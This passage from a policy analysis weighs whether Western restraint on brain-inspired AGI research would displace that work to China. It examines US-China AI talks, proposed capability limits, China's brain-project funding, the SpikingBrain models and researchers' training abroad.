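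The United States and China disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Two days after the agreement, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, as Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported.

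Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Three days before it, the United States tightened its chip controls, including on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

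At the meeting, Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders favoured at least minimal guardrails but hadn't discussed what they would be. On the same day, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

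Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, saying both leaders had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying this had "nothing to do with competition". Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention the military agreement.

The two sides have therefore held the dialogue at least once, in September. The next round was due in November, but it isn't clear whether it took place. Xinhua's account of Shenzhen doesn't mention the dialogue either. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

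None of these announcements limits training runs, chip clusters or research, or provides for inspections. MIRI suggests reaching its agreement in stages, starting with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, along with domestic tracking of chips and research. The next steps are secure channels between senior officials and advance notice of large training runs, followed by negotiated limits. The incident channel and the military understanding resemble parts of the early stages. But the two governments could stop there, and their public statements about limits so far suggest that they might.

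### A limit based on predicting text

AI companies might agree on limits before governments do. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. A government that shared this preference would be playing an assurance game.

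Their suggested yardstick, which comes from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word, or part of a word, that actually came next. If a model always gives the right word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. Lower scores are better.

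Perplexity is easy to measure, and easy to compare if everyone uses the same text and divides it into words in the same way. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought using it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, presumably because this can make a model much better at a task without making it better at predicting text.

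This test would be an even worse measure of a brain-like learner, because people learn that way and do badly on it. In *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people did consistently worse than even a small version of GPT-3. An AI that learned as people do could therefore match a good scientist and still score below a language model from 2020.

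A much more intelligent system could presumably learn to predict text well, but its developers would not need to teach it to, and it might not produce the probabilities the formula needs. A limit based on perplexity could therefore fail to cover the system Byrnes worries about. Laboratories could keep OpenAI's rule and use a different test, such as how well a system does long and unfamiliar tasks. Somebody would still have to run that test in time, and Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI might become superintelligent within a single training run. Testing finished systems also would not slow the research that leads to them.

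### What to do before there is an agreement

Negotiating limits could easily take many years, and a Western funder has to decide about grants in the meantime. One argument for continuing to fund the research is that a side that stops first has nothing left to bargain with. That argument is weakened by China's having shown no interest in such a bargain. A foundation also isn't a party to the talks, and governments are more likely to bargain over chips and giant data centres than over a few neuroscience grants.

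People who want a treaty like MIRI's have a particular reason to hold back cortical research now rather than wait for China to agree, because discovery of the cortical learning algorithm could make the treaty's chip rules useless. Unless someone else found the algorithm soon anyway, holding back this research would help keep such a treaty workable, even if China never restrained its own.

Asking China for limits on this research could also backfire, because its officials could infer that Americans consider it the shortest route to AGI. The damage would probably be small, since Xu Bo and Pu Muming have already published the view that biologically plausible learning might replace the standard method. A negotiator could reduce the damage by asking for a general rule on methods that save computing power, as Article VIII does, without naming the cortex.

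A funder could also make a limited first move, for example by declining proposals on cortical learning for two years and then reviewing the decision. In an assurance game, this might make Chinese funders more willing to do the same, if they were told about it. In a prisoner's dilemma, the West would lose two years of a small research programme, which is a small loss unless one of the refused projects would have made the discovery. The funder could also use the two years to estimate the leakage rate directly for the first time.

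## China's brain-inspired AI programme and its results

If a Western funder turned down proposals on cortical learning, how much of that work moved to China would depend partly on whether Chinese laboratories had the people, money and interest to do it. China has several large institutes for brain-inspired AI and a national programme that funds it. But little of the funding that outsiders can trace goes to learning algorithms, and the most prominent recent result is a more efficient way to run language models.

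### Ten years of plans

In 2016, the Chinese government approved a 15-year brain project covering brain science and brain-inspired research. A year later the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national plan for AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* quotes a passage that lists "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" among the parts of a new generation of AI.

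Beijing's city government was more specific about the brain in May 2023, when it issued measures to promote general AI. Hannas and colleagues describe five items in one part of the document. Four cover language models' algorithms, training data, evaluation, and basic software and hardware. The fifth, on "new paths", covers robots, systems that make decisions together, and brain-inspired intelligence. City officials wanted researchers to study how neurons connect and encode information, and to use the findings for "new artificial neural network modeling and training methods". That comes close to asking for the cortical learning algorithm, but most of the list is about ordinary language models.

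Other officials have put more emphasis on different alternatives. Wu Zhaohui, a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said in March 2024 that China must explore several ways to general AI. The examples that Hannas and colleagues quote include robots, groups of cooperating systems, and hybrids of people and machines, but not brain-inspired intelligence. A month later Beijing's Haidian district, which has about 1,300 AI companies, published a three-year plan for embodied AI. But in April 2025 Shanghai's officials listed brain-inspired intelligence as one of five branches of general AI.

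China's national plan for 2026 to 2030, in an English translation by EUCLERA, lists six groups of future industries: quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion power, brain-computer interfaces, embodied AI and 6G. Brain-inspired intelligence isn't among them, perhaps only because nobody can sell it yet. The plan also projects that national spending on research and development will grow by more than 7 per cent a year, so Chinese research budgets will probably rise whatever Western funders do.

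China has a separate industrial policy for brain-computer interfaces. In 2025 seven ministries set a target of breakthroughs in the core technologies by 2027, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *Key BCI Technologies Accelerate on the Fast Track as China Targets Breakthroughs* (2025). The Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality lists a city action plan for 2025 to 2030 and China's first prospective clinical trial of an implanted interface. News of rising Chinese spending on brain technology may therefore be mainly about medical devices.

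### Where the brain project's money goes

The clearest figures come from the brain project's call for proposals, *脑科学与类脑研究重大项目2021年度项目申报指南* (2021), in which the government offered 3.148 billion yuan (about $490 million at the time) for 59 topics. Projects normally run for five years. This was one funding round of a longer programme, not its total cost, and it was slightly less than the $500 million that Flourish alone raised.

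Twenty-two topics concern the basic workings of the brain. Seven concern dementia, depression and other disorders, three concern children's development, and two concern research tools. Most of the rest are for young scientists. The government groups the other ten together as brain-inspired computing and brain-computer interfaces.

| Subject | Topics | What the government asked for |
|---|---|---|
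| Brain-computer interfaces | 4 | Wearable devices that monitor and adjust brain states; flexible implants with over 5,000 channels; treatment for epilepsy; rehabilitation after strokes and brain injuries |
| Chips | 2 | A neuromorphic chip with at least 100 million brain-like components; a chip design that keeps learning while in use |
| Learning algorithms | 2 | Learning rules for spiking networks; reinforcement learning for brain-inspired chips |
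| Applications | 2 | Unmanned vehicles or robots that work without prior knowledge of their surroundings; machine hearing in noisy rooms |

The government didn't give a budget for each topic, but a rough estimate is possible. It planned 86 grants of up to 5 million yuan each for young scientists, which leaves at least 2.7 billion yuan for the other 44 topics. Those should produce about 53 projects, because nine of the topics fund two each. If every project got the same amount, each would get around 51 million yuan. The two projects on learning algorithms would together get about $16 million, or roughly $3 million a year. That would pay for three of the team awards that the American BRAIN Initiative advertised in August.

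On the same assumption, the four interface projects would get twice as much as the two learning projects. The real difference is probably larger, since the government lifted its usual limit on how many institutions can take part for the wearable devices, as it did for two big dementia studies. Even if each learning project received three times the average, the two together would cost only about $10 million a year.

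One of those two topics is a close Chinese counterpart to the research that Byrnes wants to delay. Applicants had to produce at least one biologically plausible learning rule for a whole network. The rule had to perform within 2 per cent of backpropagation on at least two kinds of task and use clearly less power. The comparison was with convolutional networks, an older design that developers use mainly for images. Applicants also had to build a single model that could do three cognitive tasks and learn new ones without forgetting the old.

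A team could meet all these targets without discovering how the cortex learns, because its learning rule would only have to be plausible. The call still funds research in the right area. Projects that started shortly after the call should end in 2026 or 2027, so the results may come out soon.

The 2021 call also funds work that Byrnes would welcome. By a rough count, six of its 22 basic topics are about emotion, sleep or social behaviour, and seven about perception, memory or decisions. One team was to study how brains calculate the value of social behaviour, including how altruism relates to self-interest. This is fairly close to studying how a brain computes something like compassion. If Western funders moved money from research on the cortex to research on innate drives, they would be supporting some of the same work that China already funds.

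Officials choose the brain project's topics, and applicants must cover everything in the topic they pick. Most topics fund a single project. Chinese scientists who wanted to take up a line of research that the West had dropped could apply only if their proposal fit an existing topic. Otherwise, officials would have to add a topic or expand an old one, and the change would be visible in the next call for proposals. If the number of topics on learning rules jumped from two to six after a Western withdrawal, that would be good evidence of displacement. Other Chinese funders might respond in ways that are harder to notice.

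### Institutes with different aims

The Academy's Institute of Automation in Beijing does much of the engineering. Zeng Yi, who runs its Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab, is building a platform for general AI out of spiking networks. He believes AI can be truly meaningful and beneficial to people only if it mirrors the structure and evolution of the human brain.

Much of the institute's work has more modest goals. In *Burst Spiking Neural Networks*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced the single spikes of artificial neurons with short bursts, so that each neuron could send a graded signal instead of only on or off. This change, combined with a limit on the strength of connections, raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, by 3.18 per cent over a comparable spiking network. The new networks also handled blurred or altered images better. The team calculates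 that they could, in theory, use up to 4.38 times less energy than conventional networks.

The Academy's brain science centre in Shanghai, which Pu Muming directs, studies living brains. It hosts a new state key laboratory, a research centre with formal national status. According to Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology's *State Key Laboratory of Brain Cognition and Brain-inspired Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Academy formed the new laboratory from an older neuroscience laboratory, with help from the Institute of Automation and the Shenzhen institutes. The science ministry approved the new laboratory in January 2025. Its researchers want to find out how brains form concepts, generalise and make flexible decisions, and to use the findings to build new AI systems.

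This laboratory seems the most natural place for displaced cortical research to go. It brings together neuroscientists who can record from living animals and engineers who can test ideas in software, and its official purpose includes finding new theories of how the brain produces intelligence. *脑科学与类脑人工智能*, the abstract of a talk on a Chinese Academy of Sciences website, gives an idea of what such a group might borrow from the brain. It recommends a wider variety of artificial neurons, selective feedback, connections that change with activity, ways to consolidate and erase memories, and a division into modules. The speaker also thinks neuroscience will be essential for keeping AI ethical as it approaches human intelligence, and suggests that people could learn from child development how to teach an AI morals.

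The Beijing Institute for General AI's work is less closely related to neurons. Its founder, Zhu Songchun, returned to China in September 2020 after a career at Brown, Stanford and the University of California, Los Angeles. The World Robot Conference's *迈向通用人工智能* (2026) reports that he set up special classes in general AI at two leading universities in 2021, and that his institute and Peking University founded a state key laboratory in 2023. In 2024 his team presented Tong Tong, an AI agent in the form of a little girl, and Beijing's government mentioned the agent in its annual work report.

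Zhu's plan for a "value-driven" AI is closer in subject to innate drives than to cortical learning, though he approaches it through psychology and mathematics rather than animal experiments. A neuroscientist who had lost a Western grant to study cortical circuits would be an odd fit at his Beijing institution. She might find a place more easily at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which according to Hannas and colleagues has a major stake in brain emulation.

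### What the critics of language models have in common

Some of the Chinese scientists who doubt that language models will become AGI are also building them. Tang Jie founded the company Zhipu and has designed several models. He thinks that making them bigger "still has a long way to go", but that AI also needs to act in the world to reach human level. He thinks studying the brain may suggest how. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, complains that language models waste computing power and don't truly understand the physical world.

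Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, adds that they need too much data, reason poorly, forget old skills when they learn new ones, and can't tell when they are wrong. Xu Bo and Pu are unusually specific about a remedy. Their candidates for replacing backpropagation include rules that strengthen or weaken a connection according to the timing of spikes, and chemical signals that control how easily connections change.

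As Hannas and colleagues acknowledge, Western critics say much the same. The complaint about reasoning has become much less convincing, but those about data and forgetting have held up better. Several of the critics also run institutes that would benefit if the government paid for alternatives, so they are likely to stress the faults of language models, even if they are sincere.

Hannas and colleagues chose the 24 papers to check whether these scientists' research matched their statements. A database search for work since 2021 with mainly Chinese authors produced about 35 candidates, and web searches found 43 more. The lead analyst removed 15 as off topic, and an expert picked the 24 from the remaining 63.

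Zhu is an author of six of the papers, and the three with "brain-inspired" in the title come from groups led by Xu or Zeng at the Institute of Automation. The sample is good evidence that well-known scientists at major institutes are doing the research they say they believe in. To find out whether China does more of this research than the United States, someone would have to count all the papers from both countries or take a random sample. The search would have missed a neuroscientist who wrote about learning in the cortex without mentioning language models.

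### How SpikingBrain works

A team at the Institute of Automation has produced two generations of a model called SpikingBrain. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, which came in two sizes. The smaller has 7 billion parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns. The larger has 76 billion but uses only about 12 billion at a time. The team built both from Qwen2.5-7B, a language model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained.

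The team first changed how the model uses earlier text. A standard language model compares every token (a word or part of a word) with all the earlier ones, so a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. In the smaller SpikingBrain, half the layers compare each token with only about the previous 4,000. The other half keep a fixed-size summary of the earlier text and update it with each token. The computation then grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but the summary can lose details.

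Pan and colleagues trained the altered model on about 150 billion more tokens to recover its abilities, and point out that this is only 2 per cent of what developers usually need to train a model from scratch. But Alibaba had already trained Qwen on 18 trillion tokens, and SpikingBrain inherited most of what Qwen had learned. The 2 per cent is the amount of training needed to convert an existing language model, and it doesn't mean that a brain-inspired network can learn language from so little text.

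The spikes come in at a later step. Inside a language model, each artificial neuron passes on a number, its activation. SpikingBrain turns the activation *x* into a whole number of spikes:

spikes = round(*x* / *V*), where *V* = (average size of the activations) / *k*.

*V* is the threshold for one spike, and the developers choose *k* to control how much the neurons fire. If the average size is 0.5 and *k* is 2, the threshold is 0.25, and an activation of 1.3 becomes 5 spikes. In the most compact version of the encoding, the model represents 5 as the binary number 101. Each 1 is a spike, each 0 is silence, and a spike's weight depends on its position.

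SpikingBrain's spikes are the digits of a rounded number. Developers often round the numbers in ordinary language models to save memory and energy. On an ordinary graphics chip, SpikingBrain uses the whole numbers. The spikes would matter on a neuromorphic chip that did no work for zeros, which make up about 69 per cent of the digits in the smaller model.

Pan and colleagues estimate that such a chip could cut the energy for each basic operation by 97.7 per cent compared with the usual 16-bit arithmetic. By their figures, ordinary 8-bit arithmetic would already save about 85 per cent. They say the estimate assumes idealised hardware.

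SpikingBrain's speed comes from its new way of looking back at earlier text. With an input of a million tokens, the smaller model began its answer 26.5 times as fast as Qwen. The team extrapolates that it would be over 100 times as fast with four million tokens, a length at which Qwen was too hard to run. A compressed version with a billion parameters ran on an ordinary desktop processor and wrote very long texts 15 times as fast as a Llama model of similar size.

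These gains came with some loss of accuracy. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 65.8, compared with 74.2 for Qwen. The larger model scored within two points of Qwen.

In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tried to keep more of the original model's ability while using fewer resources. Most of the new model's layers still use a summary of earlier text, but the team divided the summary into sections so that new information overwrites less of the old. Nine of the 36 layers pick out the most relevant blocks of earlier text and read those exactly. At four million tokens, the first SpikingBrain had a much larger speed advantage over Qwen than SpikingBrain2.0 did, though the two comparisons used different versions of Qwen.

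| | SpikingBrain 1.0 (2025) | SpikingBrain 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion and 76 billion | 5 billion |
| Original model | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
| Further training before fine-tuning | About 150 billion tokens | 14 billion tokens |
| Chips used for training | Hundreds of MetaX C550s | Nvidia A100s |
| Speed-up at the start of an answer | 26.5 times at 1 million tokens; over 100 times at 4 million (extrapolated) | 10.13 times at 4 million tokens |
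| Share of zeros in the spike code | 69.15% | 64.31% |

The second model scored 69.0 on MMLU, four points below Qwen. The gap was much wider on hard mathematics. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American competition for school students, the best version got 43 per cent right and Qwen's reasoning model got 73 per cent. The team simulated a neuromorphic chip for the new model and found that the chip would use 46 to 48 per cent less power than a comparable 8-bit design. Because such chips aren't widely available, Pan and colleagues also made a version without spikes for Nvidia chips.

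### Efficiency or a new way to learn?

SpikingBrain makes language models more efficient but offers almost no evidence about how the cortex learns. Both generations learned by backpropagation. Rounding a number leaves no useful gradient for backpropagation, so the first team had it skip the spiking step and treat the neurons as ordinary ones. The second team also trained its model to imitate Qwen's answers and internal signals, which is very different from learning from experience.

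Pan and colleagues compare the running summary to human memory, and the model's separate groups of parameters to specialised parts of the brain. These analogies are loose. Machine-learning researchers had already developed both techniques for ordinary language models, and how well they work doesn't depend on the comparison to the brain.

In Byrnes's terms, SpikingBrain doesn't bring brain-like AGI noticeably closer. It does show that the institute has people who can alter a large network, train it on hundreds of chips and get it to work. Those people would be well placed to use the cortical learning algorithm if somebody published it. China would have gained that skill whether or not Western funders had held back research on the cortex, because the skill came from working on language models.

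The team lists grants from the Academy, the National Natural Science Foundation of China and the city of Beijing, among others, but not from the national brain project. China therefore spends more on brain-inspired AI than the $3 million a year for learning algorithms in the 2021 call, though some of the additional money evidently goes to making language models cheaper.

### Whether chip controls push China towards the brain

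The first SpikingBrain seems to support the idea that American chip controls drive Chinese scientists towards brain-inspired methods. Pan and colleagues, some of whom work for the Chinese chip company MetaX, say they wanted to find out whether such models could be trained without Nvidia chips. The smaller model used 23.4 per cent of the MetaX chips' theoretical capacity, close to the 25.8 per cent figure for Nvidia A800s, and one training session ran for more than two weeks without interruption. However, the team had to use old versions of some standard software.

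The second SpikingBrain fits the idea less well. The team trained it on Nvidia A100s and had tested the first model's speed on H100s. The United States began restricting both chips in 2022, but Chinese researchers could evidently still get enough of them for a project of this size, which took fewer than 7,000 chip-hours. If the controls had been the main reason for the work, the team would probably have stayed with MetaX.

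China's interest in brain-inspired AI is also older than the controls. By 2021 the government had approved the brain project, published its AI plan and asked for neuromorphic chips, and Zhu had founded his institute. Xi Jinping urged scientists to seek breakthroughs in AI in 2018, and Chinese leaders have long wanted the country to control its own key technologies. The controls have probably made all this seem more urgent.

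A company short of chips will usually look for a solution that works within a year or two, such as converting a language model, as the SpikingBrain team did, or buying Chinese chips. The cortical learning algorithm might reduce the need for chips far more, but nobody knows how long it would take to find. Only a government or a very patient investor would pay for the search, and the brain project's 2021 budget doesn't suggest that the Chinese government was in a hurry.

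Still, the chip controls make an algorithm that needs few chips more valuable to China. If a Western government restricted both chips and cortical research, somewhat more of that research would probably move to China than if it restricted only the research.

### How much Beijing wants AGI

The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, argues that AGI has become one of the Party's main goals in AI. It says leaders see advanced research and the wide use of AI as two parts of the same strategy, in which useful products bring growth and public support that help fund breakthroughs. It cites the 2017 plan, a 2018 speech by Xi, the founding of Zhu's institute, local plans in Beijing and Shanghai, and a national "AI+" policy of August 2025 with targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

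Some of this evidence depends on the translation of 通用人工智能, a phrase in the 2017 plan that Chinese writers now use for AGI. Hannas and colleagues note that it can also mean general-purpose AI, a much less ambitious aim. Jamestown is inconsistent, since it quotes the phrase from 2017 but later says that policy in those years "stopped short of invoking" it. It also concedes that Xi didn't use the term in 2018. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the March 2026 plan the first important national policy document to mention AGI.

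In a 2021 funding call for the brain project, the government sought a reinforcement learning project that would move the method closer to "人工通用智能", artificial general intelligence (AGI), and build open software for developing and testing it. Officials were therefore already willing to fund research with AGI as its stated aim, though the phrase appears in only one technical topic and may have come from the scientists who advised them.

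The August 2025 policy is weaker evidence than Jamestown suggests. Jamestown concludes that the State Council has in effect made "applied AGI" a national benchmark, but the passages it quotes are about AI agents, scientific models, new kinds of company and better public services. An agent that helps to run a factory isn't AGI. If it were, almost every government that wants businesses to use AI would be pursuing AGI.

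The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* takes the opposite view, contrasting China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence and calling the story of a race between the two countries misleading. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* similarly finds that China's plan for 2026 to 2030 prioritises spreading AI through the economy rather than focusing only on the most advanced research. The brain project's modest spending on learning algorithms fits Qian's intermediate view that Beijing is "AGI-curious".

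Displacement depends more on what officials would do if Western research on the cortex shrank. If Jamestown is right about their ambitions, they might see an opportunity and add new topics to the next call. If they mainly want robots and medical devices, a project on cortical learning would have to compete with those for money, and might well lose. The record so far favours the second possibility, but it wouldn't take much to change that. Ten times the estimated spending on learning algorithms would still be only about $30 million a year, which Beijing could easily find if officials came to believe the cortex was the quickest way to AGI.

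## How far Chinese research depends on Western research

A Chinese ministry could probably fund a takeover of Western research on the cortex, but it would also need trained people and good ideas. Chinese laboratories have long got many of both from the West. If they still do, a Western cut would slow their research but also give them an opportunity to expand it. The dependence rate measures the first effect and the leakage rate measures the second. Research outside the West grows only if the leakage rate is larger.

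### Who signs the papers

CSET's 2023 study *China's Cognitive AI Research* judges that foreign support is not the main driver of Chinese research. Its team collected 850 papers by scientists at Chinese institutions, nearly all from 2018 to 2022, on subjects the team regards as steps towards AGI. Brain-inspired AI is one of a dozen such subjects, along with robotics, memory and reinforcement learning. Sixty-six of the papers also list an American institution, 18 a British one, and 38 an institution in one of eight other places. This means 8 per cent had an American affiliation, and 14 per cent had a foreign one if no paper is counted under two countries.

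The true figures are probably somewhat higher. The team recorded only three or four authors for each paper, usually the first, last and corresponding authors, so they would have missed a foreign co-author in the middle of a long list. They also left out 13 papers from the Chinese offices of companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft.

Foreign co-authorship is much more common at a big international conference. Hannas and Chang report that at the 2020 meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which covers all of AI, authors with only Chinese affiliations wrote 26 per cent of the papers, and mixed teams from China and elsewhere wrote another 24 per cent. Almost half of the papers with a Chinese affiliation therefore had a foreign one too. Much of the gap may arise because the CSET team drew heavily on Chinese-language journals, in which few foreigners publish. The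 14 per cent may understate how international China's most ambitious work is.

Neither figure shows what the authors had read. A team in Beijing could take its whole method from a Stanford paper and still count as entirely Chinese. Citations would be a more direct measure, but the CSET team didn't have the resources to check the bibliographies of all 850 of its papers. Even a full count would need careful interpretation, because scientists build on some of the papers they cite but cite many others out of politeness.

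Some evidence suggests that Chinese researchers follow the American work that matters most here. One Chinese paper that Hannas and colleagues examined in 2020 describes the American MICrONS programme as an effort to reverse engineer a piece of cortex and improve machine learning.

### Where the scientists trained

Hannas and colleagues also surveyed Chinese scientists in early 2020. They wrote to almost 850 and got 49 complete replies, 24 of them from specialists in brain-inspired AI. Of the 49, 86 per cent had studied or worked abroad, typically for a year or two, including all but one of the specialists. Most of the specialists called foreign collaboration extremely important to their research.

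Scientists with foreign ties may have been more willing to answer a survey from an American university, so the real proportions could be lower. But foreign experience is also common among prominent people. The same study profiles 20 leading scientists and administrators, and by a rough count 15 had studied or worked abroad, 13 of them in Europe, North America or Australia. Pu Muming, who directs the Academy's brain science centre in Shanghai, was an American citizen until 2017. The five whose profiles mention no foreign degree or job include Xu Bo and Zeng Yi, who lead much of the brain-inspired work at the Institute of Automation, so China can evidently train such people at home.

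Western money matters much less than Western training. Only one of the 24 specialists had any international funding, while 92 per cent had grants from China's National Natural Science Foundation. Chinese laboratories would lose little money if Western funders held back, but the restraint would still affect them through the papers their researchers read and the students they later hire.

Those students can be useful to China without going home. In *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2024) argue that China may gain more from some scientists while they stay abroad. Their main example, Gao, specializes in mechanics and materials, not the brain. He spent about 40 years abroad, mostly at leading American universities, and wrote many papers with colleagues in China. He trained 35 doctoral students and 37 postdocs, more than 20 of whom went on to prominent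 careers in China. He moved to Tsinghua University in Beijing in January 2024.

They also cite research on a Chinese programme that recruits promising young scientists from overseas. Those who accepted an offer ranked in the top 15 per cent of their peers by number of papers, and those who declined ranked in the top 10 per cent. Another study found that recruits published 30 per cent less after they returned. Some of that drop may be temporary, because anyone who sets up a new laboratory loses time to hiring and equipment, and the number of papers is a poor measure of their quality. Still, the drop is a reason not to assume that a scientist who moves to China will do as much research there. If she does 30 per cent less, the leakage from her project is at most 0.7.

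A cut to Western research on cortical learning would disrupt this training gradually. Chinese scientists who learned at Harvard or Princeton to reconstruct neural circuits would keep the skill and could teach it. But over the following five or ten years, fewer students would learn the next generation of methods.

### Zhu Songchun's return

The best-documented move from the West is that of Zhu Songchun, founder of the Beijing Institute for General AI. He was born in Hubei province in 1968 and took his doctorate at Harvard in 1996, according to Peking University. After short periods at Stanford and Ohio State, he joined the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2002 and ran a centre for computer vision and robotics there for 18 years.

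McKenzie (2024), in *Republicans Launch Research Security Probe into Former UCLA Scientist*, reports that projects led by Zhu received more than $30 million in US federal grants. Zhu joined a Chinese recruitment programme in 2010 and moved to China in 2020. The Defense Department awarded $1.2 million of the grants after he had left. Two House of Representatives committees opened an inquiry in January 2024. The Defense Department responded that many other researchers had worked on the same grants and that international collaboration had benefits.

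Zhu had plenty of American grants, so his case doesn't show that scientists leave when they lose funding. The case of Woo-Ping Ge doesn't show it either. Ge, a neuroscientist, left the University of Texas for Beijing's centre for brain science and brain-inspired research at the end of 2019. In a profile in 知识分子, a Chinese science publication, he called his old university "a fantastic place for research" and said the decision to return came naturally. China attracts some scientists whatever Western funders do, so their moves don't count as displacement.

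Zhu's career shows that one senior scientist's network can account for a large part of a country's measured dependence on Western research. CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* reports that his institute has room for 1,000 staff and has recruited about 30 leading scientists who studied at top American and British universities. Several of them had trained under US government programmes. In the collection of 850 papers, UCLA appears 28 times as an author's affiliation, far more often than any other foreign institution. Without UCLA, the American presence in those papers would look much smaller.

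The summary nevertheless calls the institute "a Chinese enterprise in spirit and approach". In a January 2025 interview that CSET's *Song-Chun Zhu* summarises, Zhu urged China to explore several routes to general AI at once instead of following the American one. If American funders had cut his field 15 years ago, he would probably have trained fewer of the people he later wanted to hire, but a cut today would not affect the staff he already has.

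### Following Western ideas

Chinese scientists often say they depend on foreign theory. Hannas and Chang quote Tan Tieniu, then a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as saying that China was still following others in AI theory and innovated mainly in applications. Zheng Nanning of the Chinese Academy of Engineering thought China would need another five to ten years, most of which have now passed, to reach world standards in basic theory and algorithms.

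Zhu made much the same complaint in a July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which 肖 (2026) covers in *WAIC 2026｜朱松纯：通用智能，必须先回答“何以为人”*. He said that China publishes many papers but has long made small improvements within Western frameworks. He thinks the real obstruction is how people think, not the foreign technology controls that Chinese people often describe as a hand around the neck. He has an interest in saying so, since his institute offers a home-grown theory, but he also knows both research systems unusually well.

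Hannas and Chang called such complaints "valid but vacuous". China can read foreign theory as soon as it appears, so in their view it hardly matters who writes it. "Theory cannot be embargoed", they added, and neither governments nor scientists want to try.

That is a good answer as long as Western scientists keep publishing, but restraint would change that. If China's strength lies in quickly improving and applying what others discover, China would lose more from a shortage of new Western discoveries than a country that makes its own. Someone who accepts Hannas and Chang's description of how China does research should therefore expect a fairly high dependence rate.

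In the 2020 survey, 92 per cent of the scientists named inadequate basic research as an obstacle to China's AI programme, and only 16 per cent named inadequate funding. Hannas and Chang report that a park for brain-inspired AI opened in Shanghai in 2018 with a budget of $1.5 billion, though they don't say how much of that was for learning algorithms. If ideas are scarcer than money, Chinese funders can easily pay for the work the West gives up but may find it harder to get results from it.

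Chinese funders can also hire a Western scientist without asking her to emigrate. Hannas and colleagues found that the science ministry's 2018 rules for AI projects let foreigners lead them while also working for an employer abroad. American law has since made this riskier. McKenzie notes that from August 2024, federal agencies could no longer fund participants in what the law calls "malign" recruitment programmes. But a neuroscientist whose federal funding had ended for good would have less to lose by joining one.

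### What China supplies to the West

Ideas and materials now also move from China to the West. An institute in Suzhou pioneered a method of slicing and imaging whole brains, and the Allen Institute's chief scientist has praised its work, according to Hannas and Chang. China also breeds most of the world's laboratory monkeys, which helped attract Nikos Logothetis, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Germany. He planned to run a $106 million primate research centre in Shanghai with Pu.

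In AI generally, Chinese companies let anyone download some of their best models. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) describes one of these, Kimi K3, as the largest open model in the world, with 2.8 trillion parameters. The SpikingBrain team also published its methods, and it built on a Chinese language model, so it didn't need a Western one.

This makes China less dependent on the West than it was when CSET collected its evidence. It also means the West depends somewhat on China. If Western restraint slowed Chinese laboratories, Western ones would have fewer Chinese papers, models and brain atlases to use, and would slow down a little more.

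### Leakage against dependence

If the West cuts its research by *R*, the world total falls by *R* × (1 − *l* + *d*), where *l* is the leakage rate and *d* is the dependence rate. Research outside the West changes by *R* × (*l* − *d*).

The table shows two cases with invented numbers. The West starts out doing 60 units of research a year and everyone else does 40, and the discovery takes 1,000 units in total. The West then gives up 30 units a year.

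| | No restraint | High leakage (*l* = 0.3, *d* = 0.1) | High dependence (*l* = 0.1, *d* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| West, units a year | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Elsewhere, units a year | 40 | 40 + 9 − 3 = 46 | 40 + 3 − 9 = 34 |
| World, units a year | 100 | 76 | 64 |
| Years until the discovery | 10 | 13.2 | 15.6 |
| Share done outside the West | 40% | 61% | 53% |

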